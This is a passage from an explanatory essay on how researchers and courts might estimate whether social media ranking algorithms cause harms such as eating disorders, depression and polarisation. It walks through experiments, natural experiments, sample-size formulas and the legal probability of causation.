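Lasting effects on follow lists partly explain the lack of change in attitudes, but several of the trials also altered very little of what people saw. Rizoiu calculates that removing untrustworthy sources took away about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. Television, friends and other websites stayed the same.

People also compensated for changes to their feeds. Users who got the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Iyer. When Facebook showed people fewer like-minded posts, they became more likely to like, share or comment on those that remained. People could compensate in similar ways for seeing fewer fasting posts, and one platform's change would then prevent fewer injuries than its own records suggest.

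Results also depend on which outcome a trial measures. Neither Meta's trials nor the X experiment shifted party loyalty, which forms over decades, but views on current events moved more easily on X. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which enforced a week of each timeline in Twitter users' browsers, found that the news they saw changed quickly, while their attitudes towards the platform and its news stayed largely stable. Results may also depend on what a trial adds to the feed. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports clear effects from giving users an incentive to follow news organisations, rather than removing bad content.

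The trials also disagree less than their headlines suggest. The significant attitude effects on X were 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on every outcome.

An effect of that size can still matter. Suppose a user becomes ill when her preoccupation with weight passes a threshold that 1% of users exceed. If ranking raises everyone's preoccupation by 0.1 standard deviations, and the scores follow a bell curve, 1.3% will exceed the threshold, so a barely noticeable change in the average produces 30% more cases. A change in the average can also exaggerate the harm, if it comes from people who were never near the threshold.

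These averages also combine users with very different levels of exposure. On Facebook in 2020, 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, but Rizoiu points out that the estimates for that group were less precise.

### How many people a rare harm requires

Surveys can measure everyone's attitudes, but only a few participants will suffer a serious injury during any trial. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

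$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the injury rates under the two feeds. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance.

In the imaginary service with four versions, 150 of 10,000 users came to harm in a year with the chronological feed and 300 with ranking. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 1,530 people per group. But suppose that over three months 10 in 10,000 users develop an eating disorder with the chronological feed and 12 in 10,000 with ranking, an increase of 20%. Then

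$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.000999 + 0.001199)}{0.0002^2} \approx 431{,}000$$

so the trial needs about 862,000 people altogether. With the same underlying rate, a trial the size of Nyhan and colleagues' could reliably detect an effect only if ranking multiplied injuries by about two and a half. When a company says that a trial of 20,000 users found no increase in eating disorders, the first thing to ask is how large an increase the trial could have found.

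Platforms have enough users to run much larger trials. Facebook had 231 million monthly adult users in the United States in 2020, so a group of 1%, like the one Twitter kept on its chronological feed, would contain 2.3 million people. Finding out who became ill would be harder. Researchers could instead measure something more common, such as dieting or body dissatisfaction, but they would need separate evidence of how often it leads to illness.

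The result of even a very large trial can depend on when it runs. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulated Italian political debate over several years and found that a chronological feed reduced engagement in most months but increased it in about a third. A trial run in one of those months would have found the opposite of the usual effect.

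### When friends and authors keep the old system

All of these trials changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of users. Huszár and colleagues noted in their study of Twitter that people with a chronological feed still see posts shared by friends who have the ranked one. Iyer lists this as a possible reason why the chronological feed did not change polarisation on Facebook and Instagram.

Assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed reduces the problem, because most of what a participant's friends share will then come from people with the same feed as hers. But friends resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. For groups of $m$ people whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the required sample grows by a factor of

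$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 2.98. The eating-disorder trial would then need almost 1.3 million people per group.

Even that would leave out the feed's effect on what people write. If a few thousand users move to a chronological feed, the woman who described her ten-day fast has no reason to write differently, since nearly all her readers still have the ranked feed. If everyone moved, a dramatic post might no longer bring her an audience of strangers, and she might write a calmer one or none at all.

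## Using platform-wide changes as natural experiments

Platforms sometimes change their ranking for everyone, which alters authors' incentives as well as what users see. Because nobody remains on the old system for comparison, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the change.

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes the system for some people or at some moment. Platform-wide changes, outages and new laws can all serve as natural experiments. But nobody assigns these events at random, and a platform may have chosen the date of a change because of the trend that a researcher wants to explain.

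### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Suppose harmful posts make up 4% of views on a service in the month before it changes its ranking and 6% six months later. The rise of 2 percentage points includes the effects of everything else that happened in those six months.

An interrupted time series uses the service's own past to estimate the rest:

$$\text{effect} = \text{level after the change} - \text{level predicted by the earlier trend}$$

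If the share had already been rising by 0.1 points a month, continuing that trend gives 4.6% after six months, and the estimated effect is 1.4 points. This method assumes that the trend would have continued. One way to check this is to repeat the calculation for dates when nothing changed. If the calculation often produces "effects" of a point or more on those dates, 1.4 points is weak evidence that the platform change had an effect.

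Difference-in-differences uses a comparison that the change didn't reach:

$$\text{effect} = \text{change on the affected service} - \text{change on the comparison}$$

Suppose the share of harmful posts on a similar service rose from 3% to 3.5% over the same period. The effect is then (6 − 4) − (3.5 − 3) = 1.5 points. This assumes that, without the platform change, both shares would have risen by the same number of points. Researchers check this assumption by seeing whether the shares moved in parallel beforehand. If both shares would instead have grown by the same proportion, the first would have reached 4.67%, and the effect is 1.33 points.

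The change must also not affect the comparison service. If people who disliked the new ranking moved there and kept their habits, they might account for 0.3 of its 0.5-point rise. The true background rise would then be 0.2 points and the effect 1.8 points. Movement between services can also make the estimate too high, for instance if the users who left were the ones who avoided harmful posts.

An instrumental variable is an event that shifts exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. It allows a researcher to estimate what the exposure does:

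$$\text{effect of exposure} = \frac{\text{change in the outcome due to the event}}{\text{change in exposure due to the event}}$$

If the ranking change raised exposure to harmful posts by 1.5 points and injuries by 3 per 10,000 users, each point of exposure caused 2 injuries per 10,000. This estimate depends on the assumption that the change affected injuries only through those posts. If the same update also introduced late-night notifications, and lost sleep caused one of the three injuries, the true figure is 1.33. A researcher can check the assumption by looking at users whose exposure didn't change. If it holds, their injury rate shouldn't have changed either.

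These methods can reveal ranking's part in a harm only if the event changed ranking. The events below differ in whether they changed ranking, and most coincided with other changes.

| Event | What it varied | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, 2018 | Ranking | A separate demotion of distrusted news outlets |
| YouTube's borderline videos, 2019 | Ranking | Many adjustments over the year |
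| YouTube's children's videos, 2020 | Ranking and advertising | The pandemic |
| Facebook's demotion of news, 2021–2025 | Ranking | Two changes of US president |
| Facebook outages in Germany, 2015–2017 | Access | Everything on Facebook stopped together |
| Australia's age limit, 2025 | Access, mainly | Some children kept watching without accounts |
| Elon Musk's posts on X, 2024 | Unknown | An assassination attempt and an endorsement |

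### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe the scoring. A post earned 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected.

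The strongest evidence on how the change affected news comes from Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, which uses Meta's data on how often Americans saw and shared articles from 35 large outlets. After the change, sharing rose by about 23% for outlets that the public had rated less reliable and fell by about 20% for the others. The two groups had moved in parallel until January 2018. Their web traffic and Google searches did not diverge in the same way afterwards, so a general shift in the public's taste for news probably doesn't explain the gap. The estimated gap may be somewhat too large, because Shaw chose the dividing line between the groups that best fitted the changes.

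Shaw then used the update as an instrument for homophily, which here means how much more likely a shared article is to reach people with similar politics than people with different politics. Shaw estimates that the update roughly doubled homophily, but the coefficient, 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, implies that it more than tripled. Each 1% rise in homophily widened the advantage of unreliable outlets by 0.41%.

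That last figure is much less certain than the divergence. The update changed homophily, but it also heavily rewarded comments and reshares and reduced the number of posts directly from publishers. Any of these changes could have helped unreliable outlets. Facebook also introduced a second update at the same time to demote distrusted sources, which Shaw allows for by treating the three least reliable outlets separately. The instrument amounts to a single before-and-after difference in 18 monthly observations. The study supports a claim about the combined effect of the January changes, which may be enough for a court if the plaintiff's complaint is about those changes as a whole.

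Facebook's reasons for the change complicate a before-and-after comparison. According to Hagey and Horwitz, comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and the company wanted to reverse the decline. When a platform makes a change because engagement is unusually low, engagement may recover even if the change has no effect.

The date of a platform-wide change is another difficulty. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) examines the pages of county-level parties across the United States. *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (Kissell, 2022) reports how many times users shared the parties' posts.

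| January to June | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |

Republican shares grew about elevenfold and Democratic shares less than fourfold, even though the Democrats posted more often. But both parties had the new feed, so comparing them can reveal only a difference in how the change affected them, not any effect they shared.

Reuning and colleagues had to estimate the date of the break from the data because Facebook hadn't disclosed when it made each change. They estimated that it occurred in autumn 2018, at least eight months after the announcement and close to the midterm elections. They conclude only that it "seems possible" that Facebook's ranking was responsible. Shaw's series, by contrast, diverge in January. Facebook may have adjusted the formula again later in the year, or local politics may have changed, but the share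 counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Demoting borderline videos and news

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules, such as videos promoting false miracle cures. It left the videos on the site, where people could still search for them, so the change was in ranking, not content. In December YouTube said that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. This figure compares watch time before and after the change for only one route to the videos, and YouTube itself decided which videos counted as borderline.

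In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021) used interrupted time series analysis to study the sharing of YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit over eight months around the announcement. Sharing of conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending declined on both services, while sharing of mainstream news videos increased, so a general loss of interest in YouTube is unlikely to explain the decline. However, Reddit users shared more videos overall from conspiracy-oriented channels, so some of the audience may have found substitutes.

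Facebook's demotion of news provides a longer record and, unusually, was later reversed. Facebook began testing the demotion in February 2021, extended it worldwide in 2022 and ended it in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compares reactions to 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations with reactions to 21 pages belonging to sports leagues, shops and entertainment companies.

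Average reactions to a news post fell by 78%, from about 2,400 in the year to March 2021 to 520 in the second half of 2023 and early 2024. Reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. A proportional difference-in-differences, which divides one change by the other, puts reactions to news 88% below where they would have been if they had kept pace with the other pages.

Both percentages probably overstate the effect. The starting period included the 2020 presidential election, when people react to news more than usual. The fall is 66% if measured from the previous period's average of about 1,550. The comparison pages may also have gained from the change, because showing less news leaves room in the feed for more football posts. If so, treating their gain as a background trend makes the news pages' loss look larger than it was.

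Even so, the basic finding is hard to explain without the algorithm. Traffic to the outlets' own websites didn't fall in parallel, and reactions nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post, around the time Meta ended the policy. Any other explanation has to account for both the fall and the recovery. But the recovery overlapped with Donald Trump's return to office, and Talaga and colleagues can't tell how much of it was due to interest in his presidency.

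The researchers used software to find breaks in the series, then matched those breaks to known events. This is reasonable when the dates of platform changes are undisclosed, but it makes coincidental matches easy to find. Their list of Facebook and Meta policy announcements has 399 entries over about nine years, or about one every eight days. Some of the matches are loose, including a break in April 2024 that they associate with the presidential election seven months later. The evidence is much stronger when researchers fix a date in advance from company records than when they choose one after looking at the data.

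### Removing access

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied whether Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. They had records of 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017. To measure hostility online, they counted the posts each week that mentioned refugees on the page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They also estimated the share of residents in each municipality who were active on that page.

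Attacks rose more in places with many AfD page users during weeks with many such posts. Between a quiet week and a busy one, attacks increased more in a municipality with high usage than in one whose usage was a standard deviation lower, and the difference was about 35% of the average attack rate. The AfD's share of the local vote didn't explain this pattern. But some other local difference might have, so Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when people lost access.

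The study uses eight large Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. During both kinds of outage, the association between online hostility and attacks disappeared. The method, a triple difference, compares busy weeks to quiet ones, places with many page users to places with few, and outages to normal service.

The evidence from the internet outages rests on very few attacks. The whole dataset has about one attack for every 150 municipality-weeks, so only about two would be expected in the 313 with outages. Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis with 500 sets of randomly chosen false outages, and the real result was statistically stronger than 97% of the results from these sets. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. There were only eight Facebook outages, though they affected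 the whole country and so covered many more potential attacks.

Neither kind of outage isolates the effect of ranking. When Facebook fails, the user loses the AfD's posts, the software that orders them, her groups and her private messages, so the baseline is no Facebook at all. Someone who reads the AfD's page directly may hardly depend on ranking. Müller and Schwarz claim only that social media helped spread a hostility that had other sources.

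Germany's 2017 NetzDG law varied the content instead, by threatening platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete obviously illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that the law reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Their result is closer to an estimate of the posts' excess share, because the law removed some posts and left the ranking in place. An equivalent estimate for ranking would need an event that changed the order of the feed while the same posts remained available.

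Australia's age limit also works mainly by restricting access. Since December 2025, the law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. The obvious design is a difference-in-differences comparison of 14- and 15-year-olds with slightly older teenagers, before and after that date. But the older group is an imperfect control because some of their friends will have left the same services.

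Many children will also evade the limit, so the instrumental-variable formula is well suited to it. Suppose that the limit reduces the share of 14- and 15-year-olds using the services by 25 percentage points, and that the share with serious sleep problems falls by 1 point relative to older teenagers. The estimated reduction among those who stopped because of the law is then 1/0.25, or 4 points. Reporting only the 1-point fall would give the law's overall effect but understate the services' effect on those users. Both figures would be harder to interpret if children moved to games or messaging apps that the law doesn't cover.

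Children can still watch some services without signing in. The platform then has less of their history to use, so the law restricts personalisation for them more than access. If researchers could identify enough of these children, comparing them with children who stopped watching altogether might help to separate the effects of ranking from those of content, although the two groups would differ in other ways.

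### A break on the day of an assassination attempt

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, found a sudden break in engagement with Musk's posts at that point. Graham reports that views rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for other prominent accounts. According to The Independent, the researchers studied more than 56,000 posts and said only that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift".

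The timing makes this a poor natural experiment. Nobody outside X has identified a change to its code on that date, and the news alone would have sent people to Musk's account. Comparing his account with others can't remove the effect of the news, because their owners hadn't just made the most prominent endorsement of the campaign.

If views rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and reposts to 3.38 times, reposts per view rose by about 42%. By the same calculation, likes per view rose by 20%. If X had simply shown Musk's posts to people with less interest in him, those rates would probably have fallen. Their rise suggests that his audience became keener or that he wrote posts his supporters were more eager to share. A ranking change is still possible, since X could have picked out the keenest viewers. Eager sharing would also bring more exposure under engagement ranking. Public engagement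 counts can't settle which explanation is right, but X's impression logs and records of code changes could.

### When creators respond to ranking

The methods for dividing a harm between ranking and posts started from a service that either carried fasting posts or didn't. But people decide what to post partly by looking at what has done well, so if ranking rewards a type of post, people will post more of it.

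Some content producers described how Facebook's 2018 algorithm change affected their work. Hagey and Horwitz report that Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. These people had reasons to blame Facebook, but they were also describing conduct that reflected badly on them. The same article reports that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This is weaker evidence, because the clashes alone might explain the increase.

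Researchers have since measured creators' responses on two other services. In 2022 Instagram began to promote video over pictures. In *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, Bauer and Soulié (2025) followed leading French newspapers and magazines and found that engagement with video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts. The outlets increased the share of their posts that contained video by 5%. The largest shift came only after late July, nearly three months after the first announcement, when Instagram had already promised to reconsider. Bauer and Soulié infer that outlets needed time to learn what worked.

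YouTube's creators reacted more strongly in 2020, when the platform turned off personalised recommendations, search and advertising for videos aimed at children to settle a children's privacy case. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared children's channels with others in a sample of 5,066 American channels. Children's channels released 18% fewer videos, and the share of their content that was original fell by 11%, which together imply about 27% less original material. Their views fell by 20%.

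Johnson and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of losing recommendations from the effect of losing personalised advertising. Some creators who had tried turning off personalised advertisements saw their advertising prices drop by 60% to 90%, so money could explain most of the fall in output. The comparison is also imperfect because channels that had made both kinds of video shifted towards videos for general audiences, which gave the comparison channels new competitors, and because the pandemic soon changed how much time children spent at home. The case does show that supply can respond quickly when a platform changes the attention and money creators earn at the same time.

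A small model illustrates how such responses build up. Let $s$ be the share of harmful posts among new posts and $v$ their share of views. Ranking multiplies the first by an amplification ratio $a$, and creators adjust the next month's posts towards what people viewed:

$$v_t = a\,s_t \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} = s_0 + k\,(v_t - s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the share that people would post if ranking gave them no extra reward, and $k$ measures how strongly they respond. Suppose $s_0$ is 2%, $a$ is 1.5 and $k$ is 0.4.

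| | Share of new posts | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| First month of ranking | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| Second month | 2.40% | 3.60% |
| Third month | 2.64% | 3.96% |
| Eventually | 3.00% | 4.50% |

Now suppose that, after things have settled, a researcher moves a few thousand users to a chronological feed. Harmful posts make up 3% of what they see, the same share as in what others publish, so the trial finds that ranking adds 1.5 points. If the platform had never used ranking, the share would have been 2%, so the full effect of ranking is 2.5 points. The trial misses the extra harmful posts that ranking has induced people to write, because both of its groups see them. A study of the whole platform could find the full 2.5 points if it ran long enough, but after one month it would find only 1 point.

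The model is deliberately crude. It ignores viewers who tire of a subject, and if $k$ were above two-thirds, the harmful share would grow without limit. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) analyses creators' incentives more fully and finds that a platform's decisions about whom to show can drive whole categories of content off the platform. The same process could therefore reduce a harm if the platform gave dangerous posts less exposure than they would otherwise get.

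The extra posts are due partly to ranking and partly to their writers, who chose to write them but would not have done so without the reward. An expert who holds the supply of posts fixed attributes all of them to the writers, which lowers ranking's excess share. Defending that choice requires arguing that the writers' decisions break the causal chain, which is a claim about responsibility that the data cannot support.

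The size of this effect on real platforms remains uncertain, and some evidence suggests it's small. Talaga and colleagues found that news organisations kept posting to Facebook at a steady or rising rate while reactions collapsed, with almost no correlation between the two. Posting a link takes little effort once a newspaper has published the article, so newspapers may be unusually insensitive to their rewards on Facebook. A count of posts would also miss a change in tone like the one the Polish party described. Still, the study shows that a large change in exposure needn't produce a large change in the number of posts.

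### Networks that polarise without a recommender

Another objection is that much of what people blame on ranking would have arisen without it. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a simple social network whose users were AI language models with assigned political identities. They could post, repost and follow one another, but there was no personalised recommender. The network still developed partisan clusters, a small elite that received most of the attention, and an advantage for more extreme voices. Most of the six remedies tested helped only modestly. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme voices.

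Their explanation is that users repost what provokes them, which brings the author to the attention of strangers, some of whom then follow. On this account, human reposting causes much of what people attribute to algorithms, and it continues under a chronological feed. If real networks behave the same way, a comparison between ranked and chronological feeds will correctly find that ranking has a small excess share of polarisation.

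However, the simulation can't show that the share is small. It shows that reposting and following can be enough to polarise a network, but ranking could still add to the polarisation. Ranking by engagement also puts reposted material in front of more people, so the two causes might interact strongly. The simulated network had no recommender, but recommenders still indirectly influenced its artificial users, because language models learn how people behave online from text that includes many posts written to succeed in ranked feeds.

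## Getting from exposure to injury

Even if ranking showed a user more fasting posts, an injury claim also requires a causal link between what she saw and her injury. General causation is whether an exposure can cause a type of injury, such as whether a feed full of fasting posts can cause an eating disorder. Specific causation is whether the exposure caused this person's injury.

Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for American judges, that epidemiologists investigate only general causation, meaning whether an exposure can cause a disease. They compare groups, and a group comparison can't show why one member fell ill. A court also has to decide whether the exposure caused a particular person's illness. The manual has since had a new edition, but much of the epidemiology chapter carried over, according to Schachtman Law's *The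 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

### From an association to a cause

Researchers often start with an association, such as more depression among teenagers who use social media heavily. They check whether chance, biased data or confounding could explain it. If those explanations seem unlikely, they turn to a list of considerations for judging whether an association is causal, which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965 during the argument over smoking and lung cancer.

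Green and colleagues list nine considerations. The exposure must come before the illness, which is the only one that every true cause satisfies. The others ask whether:

- the association is strong
- more exposure brings more illness
- other researchers have found the same thing
- a plausible mechanism exists
- researchers have considered other explanations
- illness declines when exposure stops
- the exposure goes with one illness or with many
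- the claim fits what else people know

Nobody adds up a score, and Hill himself thought that none of his considerations could settle the matter.

The strength of an association matters because confounding rarely produces a very large one. Smokers get lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers, and it's hard to think of another difference between the two groups that could account for that. The associations in social media research are far smaller, so ordinary differences between heavy and light users might explain them.

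Researchers also have to decide what counts as a dose. For a toxic substance, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) defines dose as the amount that enters the body, which depends on both the size and the length of the exposure. Studies of social media mostly use hours per day, which measures the length of exposure but not what people saw. Such a study records the same dose for a teenager who spends three hours watching football clips and one who spends three hours watching people starve themselves.

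### What happens when people cut back

Trials in which people cut back on or give up social media test whether harm declines when exposure is reduced or stopped. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting back reduced depression symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.41), after adjusting for unpublished studies. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average person who cut back ended up with milder symptoms than about 60% of those who didn't.

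The effect seems to vary between trials. May and colleagues attribute 47% of the variation in results to real differences rather than chance, and *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on social media breaks and well-being as mixed. Some of the variation may come from who took part. *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Tromholt in which people who gave up Facebook for a while became more satisfied with their lives, especially heavy users. It also describes a trial by Hunt and colleagues in which limiting use to about 30 minutes a day for three weeks reduced loneliness and depression.

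By contrast, in four more recent experiments with more than 870 people, asking young adults to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health (Dolan, 2026, *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*). But the vast majority went over their limits, so the finding is good evidence that telling people to cut back doesn't help much, and weaker evidence about what would happen if they did.

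Participants in all of these trials know whether they have given up Instagram, so those who expect a break to help may report feeling better because of that expectation alone.

Studies without a comparison group are even harder to interpret. Direct Message News' *Cutting social media for one week dropped depressive symptoms 24.8 percent* (2026) describes 373 young adults who took a one-week break. But people may agree to a break when they feel unusually low, and some would have felt better a week later anyway.

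### Following teenagers over time

Most of the trials above involved adults. For adolescents, researchers rely more on surveys and cohort studies, which follow the same people for years. *Time Spent on Social Media and Risk of Depression in Adolescents* combined earlier studies and found that the risk of depression rose steadily with each extra hour of daily use, particularly for girls. That looks like the dose–response pattern on Hill's list, but it would also appear if depression led teenagers to spend more time online. Hartanto, Quek and colleagues (2021) set out the case for this reverse causation in *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?*

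Cohort studies can help establish the order of events. *Social media and young people's mental health* (Pedro, 2026) describes a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. After the researchers adjusted for differences present at the start, time on social media did not predict later mental health. This is evidence against a large effect of time spent on social media during those years. However, if social media had harmed some participants before the study began, the adjustment would also remove that harm from the estimate.

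The way people use social media may matter more than the time they spend on it. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Addiction-like use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but the study found no such cycle for anxiety. If causation runs in both directions, a simple correlation combines the two effects, and an expert who attributes the whole correlation to social media will overstate the harm.

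Some studies convert an association into a number of cases. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a survey in Bradford, England, estimates that a three-hour daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases per school of anxiety or depression symptoms above the clinical threshold. The estimate assumes that the association is causal. According to the study, trials would be needed to establish the benefits and harms of restricting access.

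### Facebook before it had a feed

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this rollout to study Facebook's effect without relying on students' own decisions about how much to use it. It compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that hadn't, a form of difference-in-differences.

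Mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, and more students reported that poor mental health had affected their academic work. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder. The evidence suggests that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

A student couldn't choose when Facebook reached her college, so greater use by unhappy students is unlikely to explain the result. But Facebook reached many selective colleges first, so a new source of stress at those colleges could still bias the estimate.

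For apportionment, the period the study covers matters most. Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after it had reached most colleges. During the rollout, students mainly looked at one another's profiles, with no feed for an algorithm to rank. The study therefore compares having Facebook with not having it, and most of the harm it found probably arose without engagement ranking. A platform could cite it as evidence that other users' content does harm on its own. But Facebook had designed the profiles that made it easy for students to compare themselves with one another, and the study can't show how much harm ranking added later.

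### The dispute over what this shows

*A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that time on social media has "basically zero" value for predicting young people's mental health once researchers control for neuroticism, family and school. *Screen Time and How Weak Meta-Studies Misinform Us* (Ferguson, 2026) adds that meta-analyses tend to miss studies with null results and can hide large inconsistencies among the studies they include. Others reach milder conclusions. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) describes the link with time as weak, and *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of reviews have found only small associations.

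People who think the harm is real reply that May and colleagues' estimate remained above zero after an adjustment for publication bias, and that the Facebook study doesn't depend on controlling for personality. They add that controlling for neuroticism may hide some of the harm, because neuroticism is a tendency to feel bad and overlaps with depression. The average effect can also be small even if the effect on a few people is large. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports that frequent users who already have symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from cutting back.

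The evidence seems fairly good that cutting back on social media improves some young adults' mood for a few weeks. It is much weaker for serious illness in adolescents, the subject of many lawsuits. Nearly all of the evidence measures time or access, so even a perfect trial of quitting Instagram would show the combined effect of the posts, the ranking, the notifications and the lost sleep.

### Separating the feature from the content

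A factorial study could separate these causes by testing every combination of two factors. Researchers could build a video app and randomly give volunteers one of four versions, with or without autoplay and with either cooking or fasting videos. After two weeks, they would measure volunteers' body dissatisfaction on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. The results below are invented.

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
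|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos | 50 | 51 |
| Fasting videos | 53 | 57 |

Across each row, autoplay adds 1 point with cooking videos and 4 with fasting videos. Down each column, replacing cooking videos with fasting videos adds 3 points without autoplay and 6 with it. The interaction is 57 − 53 − 51 + 50, or 3 points.

A study would need about 350 people per version, or 1,400 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that interaction. That is four times as many as it would need to detect an average effect of the same size, because the interaction is a difference between two differences and chance affects both. A trial of a rare illness would need far more people still.

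The researchers would also have to decide what "the same content" means. Autoplay keeps people watching, so participants with autoplay would see more fasting videos. If participants can watch for as long as they like, the measured effect of autoplay includes the effect of those extra videos. A regulator considering a ban on autoplay would want to know this combined effect. To find out whether autoplay does harm apart from the videos it delivers, the researchers could pair each participant who has autoplay with one who doesn't, and show both the same videos for the same length of time.

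Existing experiments supply parts of this design. The browser experiment on X changed how many hostile posts people saw without changing the site's features. The trials of chronological feeds changed the ranking while the available posts stayed largely the same. None of these experiments crossed the two manipulations, and their main outcomes were political rather than clinical. The TikTok audit that searched for expressions of distress did cross two factors, search wording and viewing behaviour, but it used automated accounts, so it couldn't measure effects on depression.

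### The probability of causation

Suppose researchers have established that ranking can cause eating disorders. For a particular injured user, the remaining question is the probability of causation, the chance that a person who was exposed and harmed would have escaped the harm without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity:

$$PN = P(\text{no harm without exposure} \mid \text{exposed and harmed})$$

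On the imaginary service that carries fasting posts, 300 of 10,000 users are harmed with ranking, compared with 150 of 10,000 similar users with a chronological feed. So about 150 of the users with ranking would have been harmed without it. Even if all 150 are among the 300 who were harmed, the other 150 were harmed because of ranking. The probability of causation for a harmed user is therefore at least 150 out of 300, or 50%.

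In general, if $p_1$ is the risk with the exposure and $p_0$ is the risk without it, the relative risk is $RR = p_1/p_0$ and

$$PN \ge \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} = 1-\frac{1}{RR}$$

Here the relative risk is 2, and the formula gives 50%. In civil cases a plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. The formula exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2, so some American courts treat a doubling of risk as the threshold. The imaginary user would fall just short of that threshold.

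The evidence on youth mental health generally falls below this threshold. If Todesco's figure means that 9% more students became depressed, the relative risk is 1.09 and the formula gives about 8%. May and colleagues' estimate requires further assumptions. If 10% of users have clinical depression, symptoms follow a bell curve, and cutting back would lower everyone's symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, the proportion with depression would fall to 6.3%. This implies a relative risk of 1.6, for which the formula gives a minimum of 37%. The ends of their confidence interval give 16% and 55%. These figures are for social media use as a whole, and the effect of ranking might be much smaller.

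### Why the answer is a range

The formula gives only a minimum because ranking might also protect some people. Two very different situations would produce the same injury rates.

| What would happen to the user | If ranking protects nobody | If it protects as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed with either feed | 150 | 0 |
| Harmed only with ranking | 150 | 300 |
| Harmed only with a chronological feed | 0 | 150 |
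| Unharmed with either feed | 9,700 | 9,550 |

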